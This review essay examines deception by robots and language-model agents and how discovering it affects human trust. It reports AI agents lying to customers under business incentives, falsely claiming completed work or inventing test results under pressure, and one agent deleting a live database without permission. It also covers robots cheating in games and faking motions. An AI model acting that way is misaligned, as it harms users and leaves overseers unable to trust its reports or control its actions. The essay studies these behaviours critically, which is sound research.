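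A more serious criticism is that the researchers supplied the robot's model of its opponent, including what the seeker could do, what it wanted and how it would interpret a signal. They also gave the robot a list of false signals. Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that predicting how a message will change someone's beliefs is probably the hardest part of deception, and that they had not solved how a robot could learn to deceive. Each encounter was also separate, so the seeker could not learn from being fooled. A human seeker who followed a row of fallen markers to an empty corridor would probably not trust the markers again.

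Wagner and Arkin showed how a robot can choose a deception once it has the necessary knowledge. Most designed deception also depends on the robot already having that knowledge, including when engineers program a robot arm to disguise which object it is reaching for.

### Deception that nobody programmed

A robot can now get much of that knowledge from a model trained on huge amounts of text and images. The training data includes many descriptions of alibis, bluffs and false trails, so nobody has to give the model a list of signals. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models would mislead others through actions as well as words.

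They had the models play a version of the game *Among Us* in Minecraft. Each of the eight players controlled a character that could walk, handle objects and attack. Six were crewmates, who each had to complete three short tasks. The other two were imposters, who tried to kill crewmates without being seen. When someone reported a body, the survivors met, spoke in turn and voted on whom to expel. The imposters won if they were no longer outnumbered or if the game ran past 200 steps. The crewmates won by expelling both imposters or finishing their tasks.

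Two of the researchers studied the logs of 48 games and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act. Some were verbal, such as inventing an alibi or accusing an accuser. Others were non-verbal, such as pretending to work on a task or waiting to kill until no witness was near. A language model then labelled the remaining games and agreed with the researchers almost as closely as they agreed with each other.

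Deception was common in the first 192 games, which used two models. In an average game, the imposters pretended to work on a task about 11 times, made about 8 counter-accusations, invented alibis nearly 4 times and gave false eyewitness testimony about twice. In a second experiment of 1,152 games, 12 models took turns playing against each other. Their win rates as imposters ranged from 36.5% (Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B) to 70.8% (Gemini-3-flash).

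Winning as an imposter is a poor measure of skill at deception. Models that won often as imposters also tended to win often as crewmates (a correlation of .71), so much of the difference between models probably comes from general skill at the game.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributed more to winning than verbal deception. In the first experiment, killing when no witness was near (.43) and running away afterwards (.41) correlated most strongly with winning. But imposters win mainly by killing, so those correlations would be positive even if hiding the kills made no difference.

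Pretending to work on a task is a clearer case of deception, but the evidence on it conflicts. In the first experiment, it had almost no relation to winning (−.07). In the second, the three most successful imposters faked tasks 12.6 times per game and the three least successful 1.9 times. That comparison includes only six models, which the researchers chose because they were the best and the worst, and choosing extremes tends to exaggerate a correlation.

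The experiment also resembles the use of physical robots less than its setting suggests. When imposters had only a first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games. Ahn and colleagues therefore gave all players a map that recorded where they had last seen each other. A robot in a warehouse would have to work out those positions from its own sensors. No people played, so the experiment did not test whether these tactics would fool a human.

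An imposter who tells the truth loses, so the role itself called for deception rather than the models choosing it on their own. In Wagner and Arkin's terms, the game guaranteed both dependence and conflict. The models evidently did not need instructions on how to deceive. Some imposters received deceptive tactics with worked examples and others received only the rules and their role, and their chances of winning did not differ significantly.

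### Lying under instruction and without it

To test whether a model deceives without being told to, researchers need a setting where honesty is a real option. They also need to know that the model had the facts, because language models often say false things by mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) meets both requirements with text-based customer-service agents, which have no body.

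In a typical case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card, but the company would rather keep the money. The researchers first asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and scored it for deception only if it answered correctly. The model then dealt with a simulated customer. In one version, it had a private business goal that favoured the company but no instruction to deceive. In another, it had orders to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation.

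Across 18 models, agents made false claims in about 24% to 25% of cases when given only the business goal and in about 69% when instructed to. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 never lied in either version. With the least trusting customers, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9% of cases without instructions and 88% with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% without instructions and 86% with them. A company that tested only how models respond to instructions to lie would see almost no difference between these two models.

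The neutral question makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for these lies, but it doesn't settle what "uninstructed" means. A company that gives an agent a private goal of avoiding refunds has arguably supplied the ulterior end, even if the model chose the false statement. Danaher's definition counts the lie as deception whether or not the company supplied that end. However, a company that didn't tell its agent to lie may not know that it is lying.

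### Why trusting people are easier to deceive

The same researchers varied how much the simulated customer trusted the agent at the start. For this analysis they used the 11 models that lied most readily without instructions. They generally counted a lie as successful if the customer did not detect it and did not get what they were owed.

| | Low initial trust | High initial trust |
|---|---|---|
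| Uninstructed lies that succeeded | 18% | 58% |
| Uninstructed lies the customer detected | 72% | 32% |
| Instructed lies that succeeded | 5% | 43% |
| Instructed lies the customer detected | 95% | 57% |

The agents lied about equally often to trusting and distrustful customers, in roughly 38% of cases without instructions. But they deceived trusting customers in about 22 cases out of 100 and distrustful customers in about 7. Customers who started with high trust also lost more of it by the end.

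Most of this follows from how the researchers built the customer. They programmed trusting customers to check the company's policy less often, and a customer who checks less often will miss more lies. The study cannot show how real people would behave, and *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* warns against using its results that way, but the study does show how overtrust could leave a person exposed. For example, a rescuer who has stopped re-checking rooms cannot notice a false report, whether it comes from a drifted sensor or a deceptive program.

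### Conditions that make deception more likely

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, looked for conditions that raise deception. They wrote 1,532 tasks for software agents and gave each task a neutral version and a tempting one. The tempting version added one of four things:

- Pressure, such as a warning that a missed deadline could get the agent replaced.
- An incentive, such as a better ranking.
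- An opportunity, such as a system that checks only whether a file is attached.
- A conflict between goals, such as having to correct a decision without reopening it.

The facts and tools stayed the same. In a simple case, a tool reports that a file does not exist, and the agent either says so or claims to have downloaded it.

Temptation raised the deception rate for all nine models in all three kinds of task, by 42 percentage points on average. With temptation, agents deceived in 87% of long projects, 51% of tasks that involved reporting on tool use, and 37% of programming tasks. Xu, Yu and colleagues suggest that programming had the lowest rate because tests can quickly expose a false claim. In the tool tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven.

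Some long projects counted as deceptive may have contained honest errors, since an agent can lose track of an earlier correction. Four of the nine models had deception rates above 50% in long projects even without temptation. But forgetfulness should affect the versions of a task with and without temptation about equally, so it cannot easily explain why deception increased with temptation. The researchers designed the tempting versions to provoke deception, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often an agent would deceive in ordinary work.

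Adding more temptation sometimes reduces deception. When the researchers combined all four conditions in tests of Claude Opus 5, its deception rate was 19%, down from 59% with an incentive alone, and it refused more tasks. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar pattern with GPT-4o. In its simulation, agents worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a simulated supervisor, while unexpected events put them under pressure. GPT-4o deceived more as the pressure rose from low to high, but less when it became critical. Extreme pressure may make the temptation obvious enough to trigger a model's safety training. If so, a mild and ordinary incentive, such as a target for rooms searched per hour, could be riskier than a dramatic one.

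Across the 11 models in that simulation, the share of deceptive interactions ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the deception involved making things up. The reviewer, itself a language model, found 7.1% more deceptive cases when it could read the whole history than when it saw only the step after each event. Someone working with a robot may likewise miss a deception if she hears its reports one at a time and never compares them.

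### Has a deployed robot done this?

The closest real case these studies cite involves software. In 2025, a user of the programming platform Replit reported that its AI agent had invented data and test results to hide its failures and deleted a live database without permission. Xu, Yu and colleagues cite the case as evidence that deception by agents is more than hypothetical. But the report is one customer's account, and a language model can invent test results by mistake, so we can't be sure why the agent did this.

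Researchers do not seem to have documented a comparable case in a physical robot at work. Physical robots have misled others in experiments. Floreano's robots evolved false signals and Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot knocked over markers, but both misled other robots, not people. Echo told people about a soccer team that did not exist, and another robot got into a student dormitory by posing as a food delivery robot, but researchers had planned both deceptions. The robot that looks away while filming is a philosopher's hypothetical example.

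The lack of cases is only weak evidence that deployed robots don't deceive people. When a robot wrongly reports that a room is clear, its users will normally assume a sensor failed. To tell whether the robot was deceptive, an investigator would need records of both what the sensor detected and what the robot reported, and enough reports to see whether errors were more common when they would benefit the robot.

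## What happens to trust when a robot is found to have deceived someone?

A rescuer has no such records while she is working, so she has to judge the robot by what it does and by who gains when it gets something wrong. Experiments with cheating robots suggest that people pay attention to who gains.

### Cheating at rock-paper-scissors

In "No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot" (2010), Short and colleagues had people play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a robot called Nico. Hart, one of the experimenters, describes Nico in *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* as a humanoid infant. With one group, Nico always played fairly. With another, it sometimes claimed to have won rounds it had lost. With the rest, it sometimes changed its gesture after losing, so that it won. The players could see both hands, so nobody had to tell them about the cheating.

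Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) report in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* that players found the interaction less fair and honest when the robot cheated in either way, and that they also talked to it more. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) report that people saw the robot as more of an agent, meaning something that acts on purpose, when it changed its gesture than when it only announced a false result. A robot could announce a false result by mistake if it misread the player's hand, but a changed gesture is harder to put down to a fault, because the robot seems to notice that it is losing and respond.

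In 2015, Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues varied whether a robot cheated to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie. People were most likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win. It cheated in all four versions, so rule-breaking alone can't explain the difference. Litoiu and colleagues took the result as evidence that people evolved a "cheating detector" to protect them from exploitation. But the player also loses the round when the robot cheats to win, and people may look harder for someone to blame when things go badly for them.

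Yasuda and colleagues tested whether any bad behaviour would have the same effect. They had 80 people, split evenly into four groups, play 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. The first two times the robot lost between rounds 11 and 20, it changed its gesture to win in one group, cursed in another, insulted the player in a third, and stretched its hand in the control group.

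Players in the cheating group spoke 35% of all their words during those two rounds, compared with 15% after insults, 10% after cursing and 6.5% in the control group. The control figure is about what one would expect if people talked equally in all 30 rounds. Cursing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating also made them angry, confused or surprised. One player complained of the robot's "unreadable expression and smug attitude".

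Afterwards, players rated the cheating robot as less fair and less honest than each of the other three. In their written answers, they described it as an agent significantly more often than the control group did (p = .003), but not significantly more often than the groups whose robot had cursed or insulted them. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that cheating, more than other bad behavior, makes people see a robot as an agent. The extra talk is also a doubtful measure of how people saw the robot, because a player who has just lost a round unfairly has a reason to argue.

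### Is a cheating robot judged like a cheating person?

Ullman and colleagues compared a cheating robot with a cheating human. They showed online participants two videos of the board game *Battleship*, in which players hide ships and try to hit each other's. In one video the player followed the rules, and in the other the player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. After exclusions, 87 people had watched a human player and 92 a robot. Participants rated the player from 1 to 7.

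| Player | Trustworthiness, honest then cheating | Intelligence, honest then cheating | Intentionality, honest then cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.38, 1.88 | 4.68, 4.48 | 5.02, 5.81 |
| Robot | 5.63, 2.36 | 4.95, 5.22 | 4.91, 5.29 |

Cheating lowered trust in the robot by 3.27 points and in the human by 3.50, a difference that was not significant (p = .47). But cheating made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less so, and this contrast was significant (p = .01). Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers may have seen cheating as clever in a robot but not in a person.

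The large fall in trust is less informative than it looks. The researchers had told viewers that moving a ship was against the rules, and the trust score was an average of ratings for fairness, honesty and trustworthiness. Two of these ratings came close to describing what viewers had just seen. The viewers also had nothing at stake, so the scores don't show whether they would have relied on the robot.

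### An arm that reaches for the wrong bottle

A robot can also mislead people without speaking or breaking a rule. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) studied how a robot arm can appear to reach for one object while going for another. Their method relies on people expecting the arm to move efficiently. An observer who sees it heading left will assume that its target is on the left, because otherwise it would be wasting effort.

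In their model, the observer compares the effort of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish it, with the effort of going straight to the target. If the difference is *d*, the observer gives that target a weight of

(probability before the arm moved) × *e*^(−*d*).

Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability of each target. Suppose, with invented numbers, two bottles are equally likely and a direct reach to either takes 4 units of effort. The arm uses 3 units moving towards the left bottle. It needs 1 more to reach that bottle, or 3 more to reach the right one. The left bottle would take 4 units in all, so *d* is 0 and the weight is proportional to 1. The right bottle would take 6, so *d* is 2 and the weight is proportional to 0.14. The observer therefore thinks there is an 88% chance that the arm is reaching for the left bottle.

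To deceive the observer, the robot chooses a path that makes its real target seem as unlikely as possible for as long as possible, which produces an exaggerated swing towards the wrong bottle. When Dragan and colleagues asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a simple on-screen robot, they drew this kind of path in 67% of cases. Other paths alternated between the targets, or ran between them to keep the target unclear until the end. In an online test with 313 people, the exaggerated path misled viewers most. A deceptive path planned for a physical arm also misled online viewers far more than a direct one.

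Twelve people then played a game against the arm in person. They had to work out which of two bottles it was reaching for and take that bottle first. In two practice rounds the arm moved directly to its target. In the third it deceived them, which they could see when it changed direction. Their ratings of its trustworthiness fell (p < .01) and their ratings of its skill as an opponent rose (p < .001). They also rated it more engaging, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several ratings.

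Only seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Three attributed the path to the arm's mechanics, saying, for example, that it had to stretch out in that direction. The other two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and Dragan and colleagues counted them among the people who saw no intentional deception by the robot. On Danaher's definition, a programmer's purpose is enough for deception, so nine of the 12 arguably recognised the deception.

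People who blame the mechanics have no reason to doubt the robot's honesty. The changes in ratings seemed larger among those who saw the deception as intentional, but the researchers call this very preliminary because the groups were small. They also asked about intent as soon as the round ended, and the question may have made people suspicious. One person who saw the deception as intentional trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had played by the rules but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them.

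### Why the same trick stops working

If there are two bottles and a robot always reaches towards the wrong one, its opponent can choose the other, so she can learn as much from it as from a robot that never misleads. To give her no information, the robot has to mislead her at random half the time.

Dragan and colleagues tested this online with 51 people, who watched a dot move towards one of two targets in six rounds. In each round, people guessed the target halfway through and then saw where the dot went. One group always saw exaggerated paths towards the wrong target, and another always saw ambiguous paths. The third group saw misleading paths in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, and paths that showed the real target in rounds 3 and 5.

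The exaggerated path fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the exaggerated path fooled significantly fewer people than the ambiguous one (p < .01). People guessed wrong most often overall when honest and misleading paths were mixed, and they still tended to believe the paths in the last round. The honest rounds seem to have kept trust high enough for the next deception to work.

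A robot that misleads its partner only occasionally may therefore be harder to catch than one that does so constantly. The people in this experiment also saw the right answer after every guess, an advantage that a rescuer often lacks. If a robot falsely reports that a room is full of gas and the rescuer stays out, she may never learn that the report was false.

### Playful deception

A deceptive robot can be fun even for someone who isn't competing with it. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) based an experiment on a street performance in which an ice cream seller repeatedly offers a customer a cone and pulls it away before handing it over. They fitted a robot arm with a 55 cm rod that used magnets to hold a model cone, and programmed it to perform five tricks, such as twisting the cone away from an approaching hand or swinging it in a large arc.

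The researchers recruited 91 people and analysed data from 90. Each person received the cone once in a simple handover and once with the tricks, in random order. The researchers told them the study was about handovers but did not mention deception. After each handover, participants filled in several questionnaires, including the MDMT. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in a rating that is due to the type of handover. Values above 0.14 usually count as large.

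| Rating | Change with the tricks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| How deceptive the robot seemed | Higher | 0.52 |
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Challenge | Higher | 0.56 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Robot's transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
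| Participant's own competence | Lower | 0.62 |

People enjoyed the tricks but trusted the robot less. All three ratings of moral trust (ethics, transparency and benevolence) fell. Of the two ratings of performance trust, reliability fell sharply and competence rose slightly. Earlier work by Ullman and Malle suggested that people hardly distinguish a reliable robot from a capable one, but a robot that skilfully refuses to hand something over is an obvious exception. However, the rise in competence would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing all eleven ratings.

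The fall in trust may be only partly due to deception. When it played tricks, the robot also moved faster and less predictably near people's hands, and some participants never got the cone. Any robot that kept failing to hand something over would seem unreliable, and a fast-moving rod could feel unsafe even if nobody found it deceptive. Participants who got the cone did not rate the robot as significantly safer than those who didn't, so failing to get it probably doesn't explain the lower safety ratings. The researchers could have separated deception from speed and difficulty by announcing a catching game in advance and having the robot make the same movements.

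Kim and colleagues also varied how long the tricks lasted, showing some participants a version half the standard length and others a version twice as long. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three lengths, so the presence of tricks seemed to matter more than their duration. But with about 30 people in each group, only fairly large differences would have shown up. Even the longest version was a single encounter, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the robot teased the same person every day.

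### When the deception costs something

In *Scammed By Robots* (March 2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel described an experiment in which a robot's advice led people to lose their winnings. They recruited 48 people to play a gambling game with two robots that looked like desk lamps. In each of ten rounds, participants bet a chocolate coin on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. One robot was the dealer and played against them. The other recommended a card by pressing a button.

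The adviser was right for nine rounds. In the last round, which was double or nothing, one group received another correct recommendation. The other group received a false one that lost them all their coins, and the two robots then turned to each other and made the gesture they used for winning.

People who received the false recommendation thought worse of the adviser and, at least temporarily, of robots in general. The wider effect matters because a worker cheated by one machine may then distrust another that is honest. But the group that got bad advice also lost everything and saw the robots celebrate, while the other group got good advice throughout. A third group that got the same bad advice without the celebration would show how much of the effect came from apparent collusion rather than from a costly mistake.

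In a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues, participants had to find seven items in a scavenger hunt to win $20, and all of them did so easily. A humanoid robot called Robovie then told them that they had found only five. Science Space Robots' *Participants Argue With Robot, Accuse It of Lying, in Experiment* reports that 65% held the robot at least partly to blame. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. The participants knew the right count, so they could easily tell that the robot's statement was false, but they could only guess whether it had lied or miscounted.

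*Trust in deceptive robots*, a 2024 review by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues at the University of Naples, describes a memory card game in which a robot helper gave people incorrect suggestions. People then stopped accepting its suggestions and had less faith in its ability to succeed. This is some of the only evidence that deception changes what people do, as well as what they report. But people have good reason to refuse more advice from a helper that has been wrong, whatever its motive, so the result doesn't show that they were reacting to dishonesty. The review also reports that trust fell notably when a robot blamed a person for its own faults, and that it fell in a driving simulation once people discovered that the robot had deceived them.

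### Do people notice a robot's lies?

Deception can lower a person's trust only if they find out about it. Salem and Sumi (2024), in *Deception detection in educational AI*, tested whether 22 pupils aged 14 and 15 at a Japanese middle school would notice false statements by a robot teacher called Furhat, a robotic head with a projected face. Eleven pupils saw a human face and 11 saw an anime face. In groups of two to four, the pupils listened to ten short talks, eight of which were deceptive.

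The deceptive talks used four techniques, with two talks for each:

- Lying: the robot said that Suriname is famous for cold weather and that its people eat penguins.
- Paltering, which means diverting attention from what matters: it praised a museum about a battle with bears and invited the pupils to visit.
- Pandering, or saying what the audience wants to hear: it asked for their votes in a dispute over whether people must buy ice cream for their friends.
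- Bullshit, or speaking without caring what is true: it explained how the people of Nagoya had developed a "super sugarcane gene".

Most pupils said the robot was telling the truth. When the researchers explained at the end which talks were false, all the pupils were surprised that the robot had deceived them. Pupils who saw the human face were more likely to say they believed the robot completely (p = .01). That comparison is less certain than it looks, because the 110 answers it counts for each face came from only 11 pupils.

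The pupils had little chance to detect the lies. They could not ask the robot questions or look anything up, and they heard the talks at school, where people expect teachers to tell the truth. Only one of the ten talks, about Monaco, gave true facts, so a pupil who believed everything would have differed from one who could tell truth from falsehood mainly on the false talks. Most pupils seem to have accepted those. The experiment is good evidence that pupils may believe a robot teacher that makes things up. It did not measure how discovering the deception affected their trust, because they answered the questions about belief before they learned the truth.

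Games give people more opportunity to notice deception, but they don't always notice it. *RoboLeaks*, a 2025 paper by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues from the Naples group, reports that players may not be able to tell honesty from deception early in a game, although they become more suspicious as it goes on. It also reports that people may judge deceptive actions to be deliberate but deceptive speech to be unintentional. This fits the Nico result, where players saw more purpose in a changed gesture than in a false announcement.

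A person who lies may give it away by accident, such as with a higher voice or wider pupils, although these cues are unreliable. A robot shows no such signs unless someone builds them in. *RoboLeaks* proposes that a robot deceiving people for their own benefit should also show small, seemingly involuntary signs of the deception. The researchers hope this will limit the loss of trust and suggest testing it with students in a problem-solving game, but they had not yet done so.

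One difficulty with the proposal is that the signs protect people only if they recognise them, and then the deception will often fail. A robot that appears nervous also suggests an internal state it doesn't have, which adds superficial state deception to the original deception.

The Naples researchers are interested in such robots because deception can be prosocial, or beneficial to the person deceived. For example, a rescue robot might play down an injury to keep a victim calm. *Trust in deceptive robots* cites 2015 work by Levine and Schweitzer, which found that some lies between people can increase trust. The closest robot study it describes is a 2011 experiment in which a robot refereed a game of whack-a-mole and quietly evened out the number of wins. Trust rose when players had the deceptive referee first and the honest one second, and fell when the order was reversed. The review treats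 this as an effect of order, but the same pattern would appear if players trusted the honest referee more in both cases. The experiment does not support the idea that well-meant deception by a robot builds trust.

### How much of this applies to teams?

The experiments differ in what deception cost people, how they found out and what the researchers measured afterwards.

| Experiment | What deception cost the person | How it came to light | What researchers measured |
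|---|---|---|---|
| Yasuda and colleagues | Up to two rounds of a game | Player saw the gesture change | Ratings, reactions and words spoken |
| Ullman and colleagues | Nothing | Viewer saw the ship move | Ratings |
| Dragan and colleagues, bottle game | Time and points | Arm changed direction | Ratings before and after |
| Dragan and colleagues, six rounds | A wrong guess | Viewer saw the real target | Later guesses |
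| Kim and colleagues | A delay, or no cone | Robot pulled the cone away | Ratings |
| Heimann Saadon and colleagues | Chocolate coins | Card was wrong and robots celebrated | Ratings |
| Salem and Sumi | False beliefs for a short time | Researchers explained it | Belief before the explanation |

In most of these experiments the robot was an opponent or a performer, so people had less reason to expect honesty than they would from a teammate. Bluffing an opponent may make people more willing to work with a robot. Gray and Breazeal (2014) built a robot that could plan its actions to influence what a person believed, and had it play a competitive game. Participants were more willing to team up with a robot that had this ability. A worker might also want a robot that can outwit a competitor, as long as it never tries to outwit her.

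None of the experiments in the table kept the deception the same while changing its consequences, so they can't show whether a lie that endangers someone damages trust more than one that makes them lose a round of a game. Comparing the experiments doesn't answer the question either, because they used different robots and questionnaires.

How people find out may matter too. Someone who sees a robot cheat learns that it is dishonest but also that she can catch it, whereas if she hears about it from a colleague, she learns that she missed it and may start to wonder what else she has missed. The pupils in Japan learned of the deception from someone else, but the researchers did not ask whether they would believe the robot again.

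Almost all the evidence consists of ratings. The main exceptions are the guesses in Dragan and colleagues' six rounds and the refused suggestions in the card game. In both, people decided whether to follow a robot they had already seen mislead them or get something wrong. Someone who rates a robot as dishonest after a game may still use it at work if she has no good alternative, as the bomb-disposal crews did with robots they didn't trust to function.

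The robot's manner may also affect how far trust falls. George Mason University's *When robot breaks your trust your brain knows it* describes an experiment with an expressive and a motionless version of the humanoid Pepper. Trust fell faster and further when the expressive version behaved badly. The bad behaviour consisted of social missteps, not lies, so the result is only weak evidence about deception. Still, a friendly, humanlike robot could deceive people more easily, as the human-faced Furhat may have done, and also lose more trust when they find out.

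No experiment described here involved an established human-robot team. The closest was the gambling game, in which people relied on an adviser for ten rounds with a few chocolate coins at stake. The researchers also took their measurements within a single session, so they can't tell whether people who thought worse of robots that day still did a week later.

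## Why might a lie do more harm than a mistake, and can trust recover?

People who lost coins or rounds of a game to a dishonest robot thought worse of it, but they might have reacted the same way to an honest mistake that caused the same loss. A simple calculation helps to separate the effect of the dishonesty from the effect of the loss.

Suppose a robot tests battery packs for a rescue team's lamps and reports each one as ready or not ready. In this invented example, half the packs are ready, and the robot's tests are right 90% of the time. Out of 100 packs, 50 test as ready, and 45 of those work. If the robot reports what it finds, a pack it calls ready has a 90% chance of working.

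Now suppose the rescuer suspects that the robot also says "ready" for 20% of the packs it has found unready, perhaps because someone set it to keep the team on schedule. That adds 10 reports of "ready", and only one of those 10 packs works. She should then expect 46 of the 60 packs reported as "ready" to work, or about 77%.

| Suspected lie rate | "Ready" reports per 100 packs | Working packs among them | Chance that a "ready" pack works |
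|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 10% | 55 | 45.5 | 83% |
| 20% | 60 | 46 | 77% |
| 50% | 75 | 47.5 | 63% |
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

If relying on the robot is worthwhile only when it is right more than 80% of the time, as in the corridor search, she should test every "ready" pack herself once her suspected lie rate exceeds about 14%. That includes the 50 packs that the robot honestly found ready, so she loses the benefit of those reports even if it has never lied. She can still believe its "not ready" reports, which are right 90% of the time however often it lies by calling packs ready.

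An equally frequent error would have the same effect. If a software fault turned 20% of the "not ready" results into "ready" at random, she would again get 60 reports and 46 working packs. So if a lie does more harm than a mistake, the extra harm must come from something other than how often the reports are false. Lies may come when they matter most. A lie also makes the robot's apologies and statements of confidence suspect, because they come from the same source. People may also infer a motive that applies to the robot's other tasks.

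### Lies that come at the worst time

Random errors are equally likely on any day, but a robot that lies to protect a schedule lies when the schedule is tight. Suppose the team runs late one day in five, and the robot lies only on those days, by calling every pack ready. Its overall lie rate is still 20%. On ordinary days, a "ready" pack has a 90% chance of working. On late days it has a 50% chance, no better than if the robot had said nothing. Testing the robot only on ordinary days would not reveal the problem.

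Clustering can also make lies less harmful. A rescuer who knows the pattern can rely on the robot on ordinary days and test the packs herself on late ones. With a random fault at the same overall rate, she would have to test them every day. Bad timing therefore adds harm only if she doesn't know when the robot will lie, or if it lies when a dead lamp is most dangerous.

The situations in which a lie is useful can be rare. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, studied displays on the outside of automated cars that show other drivers whether the car will go first or give way. They applied a game-theoretic model to 484 left turns filmed at a junction in Shanghai and found 40 (8.3%) in which a false signal would leave a longer gap between the two vehicles. In 28 of these, the car would signal that it was giving way and then go first. The model predicted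 that the other driver would wait anyway and brake harder. In the other 12, the car would signal that it was going first and then give way.

A driver could therefore see honest signals in eleven of twelve encounters and a false one in the twelfth. The 28 cases look especially risky, because a driver who believed the signal and turned would cross the path of a car that wasn't stopping. The best version of the model correctly predicted 83.3% of the drivers' choices.

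### Apologies from a suspect source

After an honest error, a robot can help put things right by reporting that its sensor has drifted or that it is less sure of its next reading. Even then, words often fail to restore trust, according to a meta-analysis of 22 studies described by Hindi (2025) in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*. After a lie, the person also has to decide whether to believe the words. Honest and dishonest robots would both promise to do better, so a promise doesn't help her tell them apart. Stated confidence has the same problem, because a robot that lies about a dead battery being ready can also lie about being 99% sure.

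This matters most when the robot is her only source of information. If she can plug the pack into a tester, or an engineer can read the robot's records, she doesn't have to rely on what it tells her. A calibration check can expose a drifted sensor, but it won't show whether the robot reports what it measures.

### What people infer about motive

One dishonest act can change how people see everything else a partner does. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain this by the different assumptions people make about ability and honesty. People assume that a skilled person sometimes performs badly but that an unskilled one cannot perform well, so they treat a single success as strong evidence of skill and a single failure as weak evidence against it. Someone who hits one home run is still seen as a home run hitter after striking out. People also assume that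 honest people don't cheat, while dishonest people behave honestly whenever it suits them, so they treat a single dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty and later honest acts as weak evidence against it. Someone who embezzles once is still seen as an embezzler however long they go without stealing again.

The battery robot shows that this can be a reasonable way to think. An honest robot reports every pack it finds unready, and one that lies in 20% of such cases still reports four out of five. Each honest report of bad news therefore multiplies the odds that the robot is honest by only 1.25. About ten such reports would raise those odds ninefold, while a single proven lie rules out the honest robot. Under the idea of relationship equity, later good acts can make up for a bad one. On Kim and colleagues' account, the good acts also lose some of their value, because a dishonest partner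 would perform most of them too.

A motive to deceive can also affect a robot's other tasks. If the robot's gas sensor has drifted, the rescuer has no reason to doubt its battery tests, but if someone has set the robot to hide anything that would delay the team, she has reason to doubt both the gas readings and the battery tests.

In an experiment published in August 2025, Kox and colleagues tested the effect of a partner's motive when no lie was involved. In a virtual military environment, 44 students each went on two missions, following a partner that was supposed to detect explosives. Half had a robot partner and half a human one. During each mission an explosion went off a few metres ahead, harming no one. On one mission the partner later explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and on the other that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing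 time. Both times it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. The table gives average ratings of the partner from 1 to 5.

| Quality and reason given | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, quickest route | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, quickest route | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
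| Integrity, weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, quickest route | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed its sensor, its benevolence rating recovered completely and its integrity rating almost completely. When it said that it had put speed first, its benevolence rating fell lower than it had been just after the explosion. The danger was the same, so the difference comes from the reason the partner gave. Kox and colleagues found no difference between robot and human partners, though with 22 people per group they could have missed a moderate one.

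The result suggests that a robot caught lying to save time would lose some trust because of its priorities, apart from any it lost for lying. The partner was open about its choice, so the result doesn't show how much lying itself reduces trust.

### Apology and denial between people

Kim and colleagues also tested how people can repair trust after each kind of accusation. Participants played a hiring manager and watched a taped interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. The accountant had filed incorrectly out of poor knowledge of the tax code in one version and intentionally in the other, and either apologised or denied responsibility.

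Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology when the violation was one of competence, and more after a denial when it was one of integrity. The theory about skill and honesty explains both results. Admitting to one mistake does little damage to trust because a competent person can make one, but admitting to one fraud confirms that the person is dishonest. In WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, said that people give a breach of integrity more weight than any repentance that follows.

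Fuoli et al. describe later experiments on accusations of deliberate wrongdoing that found the same advantage for denial. However, Kim or Ferrin led all the experiments they cite for this, so more confirmation from other groups would be useful.

Denial works only while people are unsure. The participants had heard an accusation they could not check. When later evidence showed that the accountant was guilty, they placed more trust in an accountant who had apologised than in one who had denied it. A rescuer who has compared the robot's report with its own sensor records also has such evidence, so these results give a robot no reason to deny a lie that people can prove.

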